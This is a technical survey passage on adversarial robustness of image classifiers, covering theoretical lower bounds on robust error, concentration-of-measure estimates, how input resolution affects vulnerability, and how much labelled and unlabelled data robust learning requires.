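*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a more direct test. If two images from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, an adversary with budget ε can move both to the midpoint, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. If the two classes are equally common and a share m of each can be paired in this way, with no image used twice, then every classifier has a robust error of at least m/2. For a finite sample, the lowest possible robust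 error is exactly m/2 when m is the share matched by the largest such pairing.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in several datasets. In ℓ∞, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were uninformative. In ℓ2, the perturbation budget needed to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing was much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Yet adversarial training stopped converging at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10 (1.5) than on MNIST (3.8).

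This is evidence against CIFAR-10 having a much stricter limit, but it isn't decisive. A sample of 2,000 varied photographs leaves large gaps that more photographs might fill, so the classes may be closer together than they appear in the sample.

### Estimating concentration from samples

The error-region theorems depend instead on the smallest ε-expansion of any set as large as the standard error. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues estimate this minimum without knowing the density of the data. They count the sample images inside each set and search only a simple family of sets, which consists of everything outside T boxes for ℓ∞ and unions of T balls for ℓ2. They prove that the best value in the family converges to the true minimum if T and the sample size grow together at suitable rates.

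An exact search is impractical even within these families. For ℓ∞, Mahloujifar and colleagues rank images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, group the most densely packed ones into T clusters and draw a box around each cluster. Everything outside the boxes is the error set. They adjust how many images the boxes cover until the error set has the required size, then measure its expansion on separate test images.

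Apart from sampling error, the expansion of any set the search finds is an upper bound on the minimum expansion. A small expansion is therefore evidence that concentration does not force a high robust error, but a large one may only mean that the search missed a set that expands less.

On CIFAR-10, an error set containing 5.9% of test images expanded to 18.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. To compare more fairly with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search with error sets about as large as those networks' error on unperturbed images. For CIFAR-10 the estimate was 29.2%, while the network's robust error was 53.0%. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, the estimate was 8.3% and the robust error was 10.7%, close enough that they thought the network might be near the limit.

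### Half-spaces give much lower estimates

That near-match on MNIST did not last. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. The distance from an image to a half-space has an exact formula, and there are fewer numbers to tune. In ℓ∞, a half-space grows slowly if its boundary depends mainly on a few pixels and the images vary widely across it. Their method looks for such boundaries by starting from the directions in which the images vary most.

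They checked both methods on 784-dimensional Gaussian data, where the answer is known. For an error set of 5% and a budget of one standard deviation per coordinate, the true minimum is 25.95%. Half-spaces gave 26.4% and boxes gave 89.8%. The estimates for images also fell sharply:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Minimum size of error set | Expansion, using boxes | Expansion, using half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
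| MNIST | 0.1 | 1% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best half-space contained 5.2% of test images before expansion, so the perturbations added only about one percentage point. This is strong evidence that concentration alone does not explain why trained networks fail on these datasets. However, the corresponding classifier is wrong on exactly the images inside the half-space, so building it requires already knowing the true labels. Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could learn it.

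### Real mistakes cluster around ambiguous images

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) object that concentration ignores the labels. Changing the labels would not change any estimate in the table. They illustrate this with two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The set that expands least is a half-space at the far end of one cloud, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between the clouds.

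They therefore restrict the search to error sets with enough label uncertainty. For one image, this is 1 minus the share of people who chose the dataset's label, plus the largest share who chose any other single label. If the dataset's label is "cat", and 70% of people say "cat" and 30% say "dog", the uncertainty is 0.6. The human judgements come from CIFAR-10H, which covers all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Average uncertainty was below 0.1 over the whole test set but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust models got wrong.

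Requiring an average of at least 0.17 lowered the estimated maximum robust accuracy at 8/255 from 90% to about 82%, for classifiers with a standard error of at least 8%. The best model at the time reached 66%. About 8 points of its 34% robust error were ordinary mistakes. On these estimates, concentration accounts for 2 more points and ambiguous images for another 8, which leaves 16 unexplained.

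A classifier might be able to exceed 82%. The search could have missed a better error set, and the 0.17 threshold comes from the mistakes of existing models. A future classifier might make different or fewer mistakes.

### A robust classifier needs localised classes, but also separation

Pal and colleagues reason from robustness back to the data. They call a distribution "concentrated" when nearly all its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume. "Localised" is a safer word, since concentration of measure is a different property. They scale the images to fit inside a ball of radius 1, with every image at least ε from the edge. If some classifier f has robust error at most δ in ℓ2, at least one class must be localised:

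1. Robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a robust error of at most δ. Let A be the region where f gives that class's label.
2. A point of this class is safe only if everything within ε of it that could be an input lies in A. Because no image is near the edge of the ball, the safe images all lie in the ε-shrinkage of A, the set of points whose whole ε-ball fits inside A. This shrinkage therefore holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
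3. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volume of two sets to the volume of their sum, limits the shrinkage to (1 − ε)^d times the volume of A. This is at most e^(−dε) times that volume.

With ε = 0.1 and d = 784, nearly all of the class must lie in a region with about 10⁻³⁶ of A's volume. If K classes are equally common, the same argument applies to each with Kδ in place of δ.

The condition is less demanding than the number makes it seem, because in high dimension a set can have a tiny volume and still be almost as wide as the whole space. If every image is at least ε from the edge of the unit ball, all of them lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)^d of the full volume. Robustness also requires the class to occupy a similarly small share of its own region A.

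Localisation alone isn't enough for robustness, because every class could occupy the same tiny set, and then no classifier could tell them apart even without an adversary. Pal and colleagues therefore define strongly localised distributions, which add separation between classes. Each class k has a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. For such distributions, there is a classifier with robust error at most δ + γ.

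The robust classifier assigns label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, except points that are also within ε of another class's set. If an image in Sₖ is more than 2ε from the other sets, a perturbation of size ε keeps it within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from the others, so its label stays the same. The proof depends only on the distance between the sets, so it holds whatever the volume of Sₖ.

The pairing argument shows that the 2ε cannot be reduced to ε in general, although Pal and colleagues hope that a better construction could do this. If each class is a single point and the two points are 1.5ε apart, each lies outside the other's ε-expansion, but an adversary can still move both to the midpoint.

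### Two classes near flat subspaces

Pal and colleagues give an example in the cube where every coordinate runs from −1 to 1. Class 1 is uniform over the thin slab where |x₁| ≤ t/2, and class 2 over the one where |x₂| ≤ t/2. Each slab surrounds a flat subspace with one dimension fewer than the cube.

The classifier gives label 1 to points near the first slab, including those near both, and label 2 to points near only the second. A class 1 point can be unsafe only if |x₂| ≤ t/2 + 2ε, since otherwise no allowed change brings it close enough to the second slab. Because x₂ is uniform between −1 and 1, the probability of meeting this condition is t/2 + 2ε. The same bound holds for class 2, so the robust error is at most t/2 + 2ε. With t = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 10.5% in any dimension.

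In this case, each slab fills 0.5% of the cube, which is not exponentially small. Under the formal definition, Pal and colleagues' volume bound is exponentially small only when t is below e^(−d). The example works because the slabs are far apart except where they cross.

The guarantee also depends on a fixed ℓ2 budget, and it is no better than guessing once ε reaches about 0.25. A budget of 0.01 × √d reaches that level at d = 625. Classes on subspaces of much lower dimension can withstand larger budgets. Suppose class 1 has its first d/2 coordinates fixed at 0 and the rest uniform, while class 2 has the reverse. A typical point is then about 0.41√d from the other class, so the separation argument works for budgets up to about 0.2√d.

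It is harder to establish whether natural images are separated like this. Pal and colleagues argue that a small ℓ2 change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to produce a picture of a cat. This is plausible, but it relies on the human robustness that the theory was meant to explain. They add that the sets of dog and cat pictures may be so complicated that finding a robust classifier is computationally hard even though one exists.

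### Three proposed escapes

The cube theorem gives no bound if images lie on a **low-dimensional manifold**, a curved surface inside the cube. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel gives the class a positive volume, so the theorem applies to the noisy images.

The reply is correct but may not help much. Suppose a class of 784-pixel images varies freely in 100 coordinates and is constant in the other 684. Adding noise of up to 0.1 in either direction gives a peak density of about 5⁶⁸⁴. The cube bound then gives no guarantee for ℓ2 budgets below about 18.7, which is two-thirds of the cube's diagonal. The generator theorem is a stronger reply because it still applies when the manifold is the output of a smooth function of Gaussian noise.

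If a classifier abstains on most of the cube, an adversary can still push ordinary images into the unlabelled region. Zhang and Evans tested a milder form of abstention, in which an adversarially trained model skipped the 2% of CIFAR-10 test images with the highest label uncertainty. Its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had previously failed on every skipped image. The gain is small, and it relied on human judgements of each test image, which a deployed classifier would not have.

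**Reducing the dimension** means compressing the input before classifying it, for example with JPEG or an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that this could increase robustness if accuracy holds up and the peak density does not rise much. Compression can only help training get closer to R*, because a compressor followed by a classifier is still a classifier of the original images and cannot have a lower robust error than R*. Even this benefit is uncertain in practice, since attackers have already broken defences based on autoencoders.

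## Why do trained networks become easier to fool as inputs grow larger?

Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 doesn't show how higher resolution affects networks trained on real photographs, because the two datasets differ in content. Enlarging digits by copying pixels doesn't show this either, because it adds no detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same high-resolution images to several sizes and trained separate networks at each size. The networks for larger images were easier to fool, even though the classes at those sizes were further from meeting the conditions under which adversarial examples have been proved inevitable.

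### The same images at four resolutions

The experiments used three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of ten generators made each one. The images were 64, 128, 256 or 400 pixels on a side, so the input dimension d ranged from 12,288 to 480,000.

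At each size, they trained 16 networks per dataset by combining four architectures with four defence settings. MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The fourth architecture was a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder whose weights stayed fixed. The defence settings were adversarial training, JPEG compression, denoising and no defence.

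Projected gradient descent then searched for the smallest change that fooled each network. The table gives the mean squared change per coordinate (MSE) that was enough to fool the most robust of the 16 networks on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Coordinates run from 0 to 1, and the last column converts the MSE into a Euclidean length.

| Dataset | MSE at 64 (× 10⁻⁶) | at 128 | at 256 | at 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 → 400 |
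|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 | 0.9 → 1.3 |

On Food-30, the typical change fell from 4.5 brightness steps of an 8-bit image to 1.9. Food-30 gives the clearest comparison because the same network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at every resolution. All 16 Food-30 networks became easier to fool at every increase in resolution. On the other two datasets, the most robust architecture changed with resolution, which could account for some of the drop.

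"Easier" here means that a smaller change per pixel is enough to fool the network. The total Euclidean length of that change grew with image size, so the high-resolution networks would have looked more robust under a fixed ℓ2 budget. The per-pixel measure probably better reflects how visible a change is. The networks for larger images also tended to be more accurate on unperturbed images, so they could still classify more images correctly when the perturbation was very small.

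### Classes take up less volume as resolution rises

To measure localisation, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary most and least. They computed λ = −ln(volume)/d. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ), so a larger λ means a more tightly packed class.

For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. The classes also shrank relative to a box around the whole dataset.

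These estimates are rough. A box in d dimensions has zero volume unless the sample has more than d images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used flips, rotations, crops and other alterations to turn a few hundred originals per class into at least 30,000 images. At 96 × 96, d is 27,648, and a sample barely larger than d looks artificially thin in some directions. With 30,000 independent Gaussian points, this effect would raise λ by only about 0.4 between the two sizes, but it may be larger here because altered copies of the same photograph are far from independent.

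Even the smallest of these values makes the cube theorem's bound too weak to explain the attacks in the table. A class inside such a box has a peak density of at least e^(λd), so the bound is uninformative until the MSE reaches roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80, this threshold is about 0.25, which is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. The attacks needed less than 0.3% of that MSE.

The proofs therefore weaken as resolution rises, yet attacks get easier. The averaging argument for enlarged digits also shows that the best achievable robustness, measured per pixel, doesn't have to fall with resolution. A classifier of 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block and pass the result to a 64 × 64 network trained on such averages. An attacker would then need at least as large a change per pixel as on the small images. The classifier would lose any accuracy that the finer detail would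 have added.

### Aiming at a particular wrong label

An attacker may want a specific wrong answer rather than any error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem to these targeted attacks by expanding the target label's region twice. If the region fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, a first expansion of √(ln(1/V₀)/π) is enough to cover half the cube. The usual concentration bound then applies to the second expansion. The distance added by the first expansion doesn't depend on the input dimension d. For V₀ = 1/30 it is 1.04, which nearly doubles a budget of 0.01 × √d for 64 × 64 images but adds only 15% for 400 × 400 images.

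The theorem assumes a bounded peak density, so it can't explain the results on real images, but the experiments agree with it fairly well. On Food-30, targeted attacks needed, averaged over target labels, 3.6 times the MSE of untargeted ones at 64 × 64 and 2.6 times at 400 × 400. For the hardest target, the ratio fell from 5.5 to 4.4. The ratio showed no steady trend on ResynthDB. Measured by Euclidean length, targeted perturbations were on average less than twice as long as untargeted ones on every dataset and at every size.

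### How input gradients grow with dimension

If the best possible classifier doesn't become easier to fool as inputs grow larger, the cause must lie in the networks that training produces. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues look for the cause in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss changes with each input coordinate.

A small change to the input changes the loss by approximately a weighted sum, as in the linear example, with the gradient coordinates as the weights. If these have a typical size g, changing each of the d input coordinates by at most ε (an ℓ∞ limit) can raise the loss by about εdg. An ℓ2 limit of ε√d gives the same result, because the gradient's Euclidean length is about g√d. For a fixed ε, the increase in loss therefore stays constant as images grow only if g shrinks like 1/d.

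In a newly initialised network, g shrinks only like 1/√d. The one-neuron version of this follows directly from the usual size of the starting weights. For deep networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the argument goes as follows:

1. The derivative of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths that connect them. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active, and zero otherwise.
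2. The weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so different paths cancel on average when we square the sum. The expected square is the sum of the paths' own expected squares.
3. Standard initialisation gives the weights into a unit with k inputs a variance of 2/k, and about half of the units are active. Each step along a path therefore contributes a factor of 1/k.
4. Now imagine walking backwards from the output and choosing one of the k inputs at random at each unit. The probability of taking a given path is the same product of 1/k factors. These probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient's expected squared length is about 1, whatever the depth, width or layout of the network.
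5. Spread evenly over d coordinates, a squared length of 1 gives each coordinate a size of about 1/√d. The damage εdg is then about ε√d.

The derivation covers both convolutional and fully connected networks. It holds only before training, because training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether networks still become more vulnerable with input size after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 up to 256 pixels on a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy did not change with size, but the sum of the absolute gradient coordinates still grew like √d, where d is the input dimension, and the networks became more vulnerable. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about that point. Since copying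 pixels does not change the theoretical limit on robustness, this is good evidence that the network and its training can make larger inputs easier to attack even when the data do not contribute to the effect.

The gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap grew like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks behave roughly as they did before training when inputs are away from the training points.

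The resolution study allows a rough check on this account. If the score margin and the gradient's Euclidean length stayed constant, the shortest successful change would have a constant ℓ2 length, and its MSE would fall in proportion to 1/d, or by a factor of 39 from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. The most robust networks' MSE fell by factors of 15, 6 and 22, so they did better than the initialisation rule predicts but worse than a classifier that averages blocks first.

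### Random networks already have adversarial examples

A large gradient suggests that a small change to the input can flip the label, but this holds only if the gradient stays about the same along the way. Several proofs show that it does for networks with random weights. For an input of length √d, the output and gradient of such a network both stay roughly the same size as d grows. A linear function with those values would change sign after a step of roughly constant length, which is about 1/√d of the input's length. The difficult part is showing that the network is close enough to linear over that distance.

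Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that most ReLU networks can be fooled by small changes to the input if their depth is fixed and every layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the narrowing condition for two-layer networks and showed that one gradient step is enough to find such a change. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this result to any fixed depth, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, dropped the width condition and allowed activations other than ReLU.

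This vulnerability depends on some limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that when the number of layers grows like a power of the input dimension d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, so nearby inputs all get the same label.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives a shorter proof that again uses concentration of measure. In the fully connected case, rotating the input has the same effect on the output's distribution as redrawing the first layer's random weights. A fixed image in a random network therefore behaves like a random point on a sphere in a fixed network. If the units are symmetric, so that negating the input negates the output, each label covers half of that sphere, and nearly every point is close to the half with the other label. Because the randomness comes from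 the weights and not the data, the argument works for any single image, however tightly the images in its class cluster.

For convolutional networks, the rotation acts only on the channels at each position (three for a colour image). With c channels, Daniely proves that an adversarial example exists at a distance of order 1/√c times the input's length, or of order 1/√(c × min(c, m)) times its length for a typical input with m positions. Once m exceeds c, adding pixels doesn't improve the bound, and with three colour channels it is too weak to be informative about photographs.

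A random network's labels are arbitrary, so these theorems concern changes in prediction, not errors. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer for data confined to a linear subspace, proving that ordinary training leaves large gradients in the directions perpendicular to it. Enlarged CIFAR-10 images lie on such a subspace, which may be why the √d growth persisted after training on them.

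### Networks that ignore most of the difference between classes

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) compare a network with the best classifier for the same data. Their simplest theorem concerns d points in d dimensions, each with independent standard normal coordinates and its own class. The points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point's class withstands any change shorter than about √(d/2).

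Suppose a linear network gives each point a score of exactly 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class. The score for the last class must be 0 at the other d − 1 points, which span every direction except one, so it can depend only on the input's component in the remaining direction. The last point has length about √d, but its component in that direction is a standard normal number, typically about 1 in size. An attacker can erase this component and make a similar adjustment in one other direction to raise another class's score to 1. The size of the whole change doesn't grow with d, so the network is only about 1/√d as robust as the nearest-point classifier.

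Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, and they prove the same scaling for a two-class problem with 2^d points. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) had proposed the feature compression hypothesis in more general terms.

The fragility in the d-point theorem comes from requiring scores of exactly 0 and 1, not from the linear architecture. Choosing the nearest point xⱼ is the same as choosing the highest value of xⱼ·x − ‖xⱼ‖²/2, which is a linear score plus a constant. A linear network can therefore be as robust as the best classifier on this data, and whether it is depends on which solution training picks.

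For nonlinear networks, the argument is geometric. On the straight line from an image to the nearest image of another class, the gap between the two classes' scores changes at a rate proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between the line and the gap's gradient. An attack that follows the gradient changes the gap at the full rate, so if the gradient's size stays about the same, the attack has to move only about cos θ times the distance to that image. For a random direction in d input dimensions, cos θ is about 1/√d.

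Linear networks trained at d = 12 had an average ratio of 0.36, close to the predicted 0.33. On ImageNet, four pictures of English springer spaniels needed changes of 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound picture to fool the network, against predictions of 3% to 8%. This test is very small, and the prediction is just the difference in score between the two pictures divided by the gradient's length, so the match mostly confirms that the network is nearly linear close to the image. The nearest Afghan hound picture in the dataset may also be much further away than the nearest possible one, which would make the ideal classifier look more robust than it is.

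### Separating the data from the architecture

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the resolution effect comes from geometry and data or from the architecture. Architecture alone doesn't easily explain it, because the effect also appears with the CLIP classifier, which resizes every image to 224 × 224 and always uses the same encoder. The MSE needed to fool the undefended version on Food-30 fell by a factor of 6.5 as images grew from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and the gradient of a growing input layer can't be responsible for that drop. The larger images have more fine detail for the classifier to rely on, and an attack that acts before the resizing can also use finer patterns.

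*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes a way to isolate the effect of the attacker's freedom by keeping the images at 224 × 224 and restricting the perturbation to a subspace of chosen dimension. One could isolate the effect of detail by blurring high-resolution photographs to the detail of 64 × 64 images without changing their size, then training the same architecture on the blurred and sharp versions. If both networks were equally fragile, the number of inputs would be the likelier cause. If the network trained on sharp images were more fragile, it would probably be relying on fine cues that are easy to disturb. That would fit the large drop on ResynthDB, where the traces that distinguish image generators are likely to be faint.

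Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a related test with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes. Vulnerability again grew with resolution, but adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the original 256 × 256 images than on shrunken copies. Fine detail can therefore help a network that is trained strongly enough against attacks, even if it makes an ordinarily trained network more vulnerable.

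## How many more training examples does robustness cost?

A network can learn to resist attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted almost the whole training set even under attack. Its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack but 47% under attack, and the latter was roughly 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on the images it had seen, and training had found suitable parameters, so the gap may have come from too little data. Schmidt and colleagues therefore compared the number of examples that standard and robust learning need to reach a given error, known as their sample complexity, on data simple enough to analyse exactly.

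### Two overlapping clouds

In the main model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ plus noise. The vector θ is unknown and has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate is an independent normal variable with standard deviation s. The two classes therefore form round clouds centred at θ and −θ. The interesting case is when s is of order d^(1/4), because a single coordinate is then almost useless for guessing the label, while all d together nearly determine it.

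A natural classifier averages yx over the n training examples and labels each new input by the sign of its inner product with that average. Let w be the average rescaled to length 1. The score y(w·x) of a new input has a mean of about √d/√(1 + s²/n) and standard deviation s. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates, a drop of at most ε√d.

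With one example, the mean score is about √d/s. If s is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), the mean score is several times s, and the standard error is below 1%. But w consists mostly of noise spread over all the coordinates, so the adversary can lower the score by about 80% of the maximum, ε√d. This cancels the mean score once ε is slightly larger than 1/s, which is of order d^(−1/4).

More examples average out the noise and raise the mean score towards √d. The mean score exceeds ε√d once n is greater than ε²s²/(1 − ε²), which is of order ε²√d for small ε. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant multiple of ε²√d examples is enough for a robust error of 1% when ε is between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range, one example is enough. A classifier built from the true θ would have a mean score of √d and could withstand any ε well below 1. R* is therefore close to zero, and the extra examples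 are needed only to find the robust classifier.

The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph (d = 150,528). These figures leave out the constants, so they show only how the number of examples needed grows with d. A direct calculation for the averaging classifier gives smaller numbers. Suppose every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and s is the largest value at which one example still gives a standard error of 1%. To reach a robust error of 1% against ε = ½, the classifier needs about 14 examples at d = 3,072 and about 50 at d = 150,528.

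In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) rescale the model so that standard learning takes n₀ examples. Robust learning then takes about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, so the factor is large only when d is much greater than n₀/ε⁴. CIFAR-10 falls outside that range, because networks need thousands of labelled images to classify it well and each image has only 3,072 dimensions. Robust learning does seem to need more data on CIFAR-10, but the formula doesn't predict how much more.

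### Why no algorithm can manage with far fewer

Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound for every algorithm, which rules out the possibility that averaging is simply a poor method. They draw θ at random, with independent standard normal coordinates, and show that the robust error is close to ½ on average over θ. So for every algorithm, some θ gives a robust error at least that large.

1. Multiply each training input by its label. The results are n independent draws from a cloud centred at θ. Call their average z.
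2. By Bayes' rule, the learner's knowledge of θ after seeing the data is a normal distribution, called the posterior. Its centre is m = z·n/(n + s²), and it has the same variance in every coordinate.
3. Given the training data, a new input from class +1 is therefore normally distributed around m, and one from class −1 around −m, with equal spread.
4. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε in size, the adversary can subtract m from every input of class +1 and add m to every input of class −1. Both classes then have exactly the same distribution, centred at zero.
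5. Suppose the classifier gives the label +1 to a share q of that distribution. It is wrong on a share q of class −1 and a share 1 − q of class +1, so its average error is ½ whatever q is.
6. Each coordinate of m is normal with standard deviation √(n/(n + s²)). If n is at most ε²s²/(8 log d), all d coordinates are within ε with probability at least 1 − 1/d, and the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d).

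When s is of order d^(1/4), the limit in the last step is of order ε²√d/log d, which matches the averaging method up to a factor of log d.

A larger model cannot help, because the classifier enters the proof only in step 5, as a division of the input space into two regions. A linear rule and a network with a trillion parameters both get ½. The shift m depends on the training data but not on the classifier, so the same shift works against any classifier trained on those examples. This gives a simple model of transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. Someone who knew θ could still label nearly all the shifted inputs correctly if ε is well below 1.

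The proof works because standard classification can add up weak evidence from all d coordinates, while the adversary only has to cancel the learner's information about each coordinate, which is very little when there are few training examples.

The bound may not apply to real images if their noise is smaller than the model assumes, or if the learner starts with some knowledge of θ. An algorithm built for one particular θ needs no examples, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that an architecture suited to images could supply part of this knowledge. The bound's constants are also weak. If s is small enough for their proof to guarantee 1% standard error from one example, the lower bound at ε = ¼ does not exceed one example until d reaches about 10¹¹. The bound shows how the required number of examples grows with d, but it is little help in deciding how many images to collect.

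### Binary pixels make the cost avoidable

The second model resembles MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or almost white. The two classes have opposite patterns of d values, each +1 or −1. Each pixel of an image matches its class pattern with probability ½ + τ. One training example is again enough for a standard error of 1% if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). For d = 784, τ = 0.23 is enough, which means that about 73% of the pixels match.

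Linear classifiers need about as many extra examples for robustness as before. Weighting every pixel by the class pattern gives a mean score of 2τd, and the adversary can lower it by εd, so this classifier fails once ε is much above 2τ. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/6 when ε exceeds 3τ, however many examples it learns from. When ε is smaller but still of order τ, learning a robust linear classifier takes at least order √d/log d examples.

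A slightly different classifier avoids this by first rounding each pixel to +1 or −1 according to its sign. The original pixels were all +1 or −1, so no change smaller than 1 can alter the rounded image. With this rounding, the classifier learned from a single example has a robust error of 1%.

Rounding doesn't help with the Gaussian clouds because their coordinates can take any value, so there are no gaps between values that would let rounding remove a perturbation. The two models are about equally easy to learn without an adversary, so standard sample complexity doesn't reliably predict robust sample complexity. The binary model also shows that the choice of classifier can change how much data robustness requires, although the change here comes from the rounding step, not the number of parameters.

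Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust, and at ε = 0.1 this change alone brought its robustness close to the best published results at the time. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" also reports experiments on networks trained on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given accuracy took many more training images with an attack than without one. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did. Networks trained on all of MNIST reached a robust accuracy of about 90%, with little difference between training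 and test images. When these results were published in 2018, no known method exceeded 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The results agree with the theory that robustness requires more data, but the experiments don't test whether the extra data required grows like √d.

### Unlabelled data can pay most of the cost

The lower bound counts labelled examples, but in the cloud model the learner mostly lacks a precise estimate of θ, and unlabelled inputs also contain information about θ. Carmon and colleagues use this in a method called self-training. The learner averages the labelled examples to get a first classifier and uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs. It then multiplies each of those inputs by its guessed label and averages the results.

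The guesses can be wrong quite often. Suppose the first classifier mislabels a third of the inputs. Correct guesses contribute +θ to the average and wrong ones contribute −θ, which leaves θ × (⅔ − ⅓) = θ/3. Shrinking a linear classifier's weights by a constant factor changes no label, so the only harm from the errors is a weaker signal. The noise averages out as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. The guessed labels depend on the noise, but only on its component in one direction, and the resulting bias is small compared with θ when d is large.

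Carmon and colleagues prove that n₀ labelled examples and 288·n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones are enough for the final classifier to have an expected robust error of at most 0.1%. The corresponding constant for labelled examples is 4, so using unlabelled data increases the total number of inputs by a constant factor but requires only as many labels as standard learning. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, prove a similar result with one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached the same conclusion independently, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) still uses the cloud model to argue that on the order of √d unlabelled points close the gap.

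Uesato and colleagues split a neural network's robust error into the standard error and the chance that an attack changes the network's prediction. The second part doesn't depend on true labels, so training can reduce it using unlabelled images. It is also the larger part in practice, as in Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

Uesato and colleagues hid most of the labels in two datasets and measured accuracy under a 20-step attack, with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for SVHN:

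| Dataset | Labelled images | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images added | With all the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

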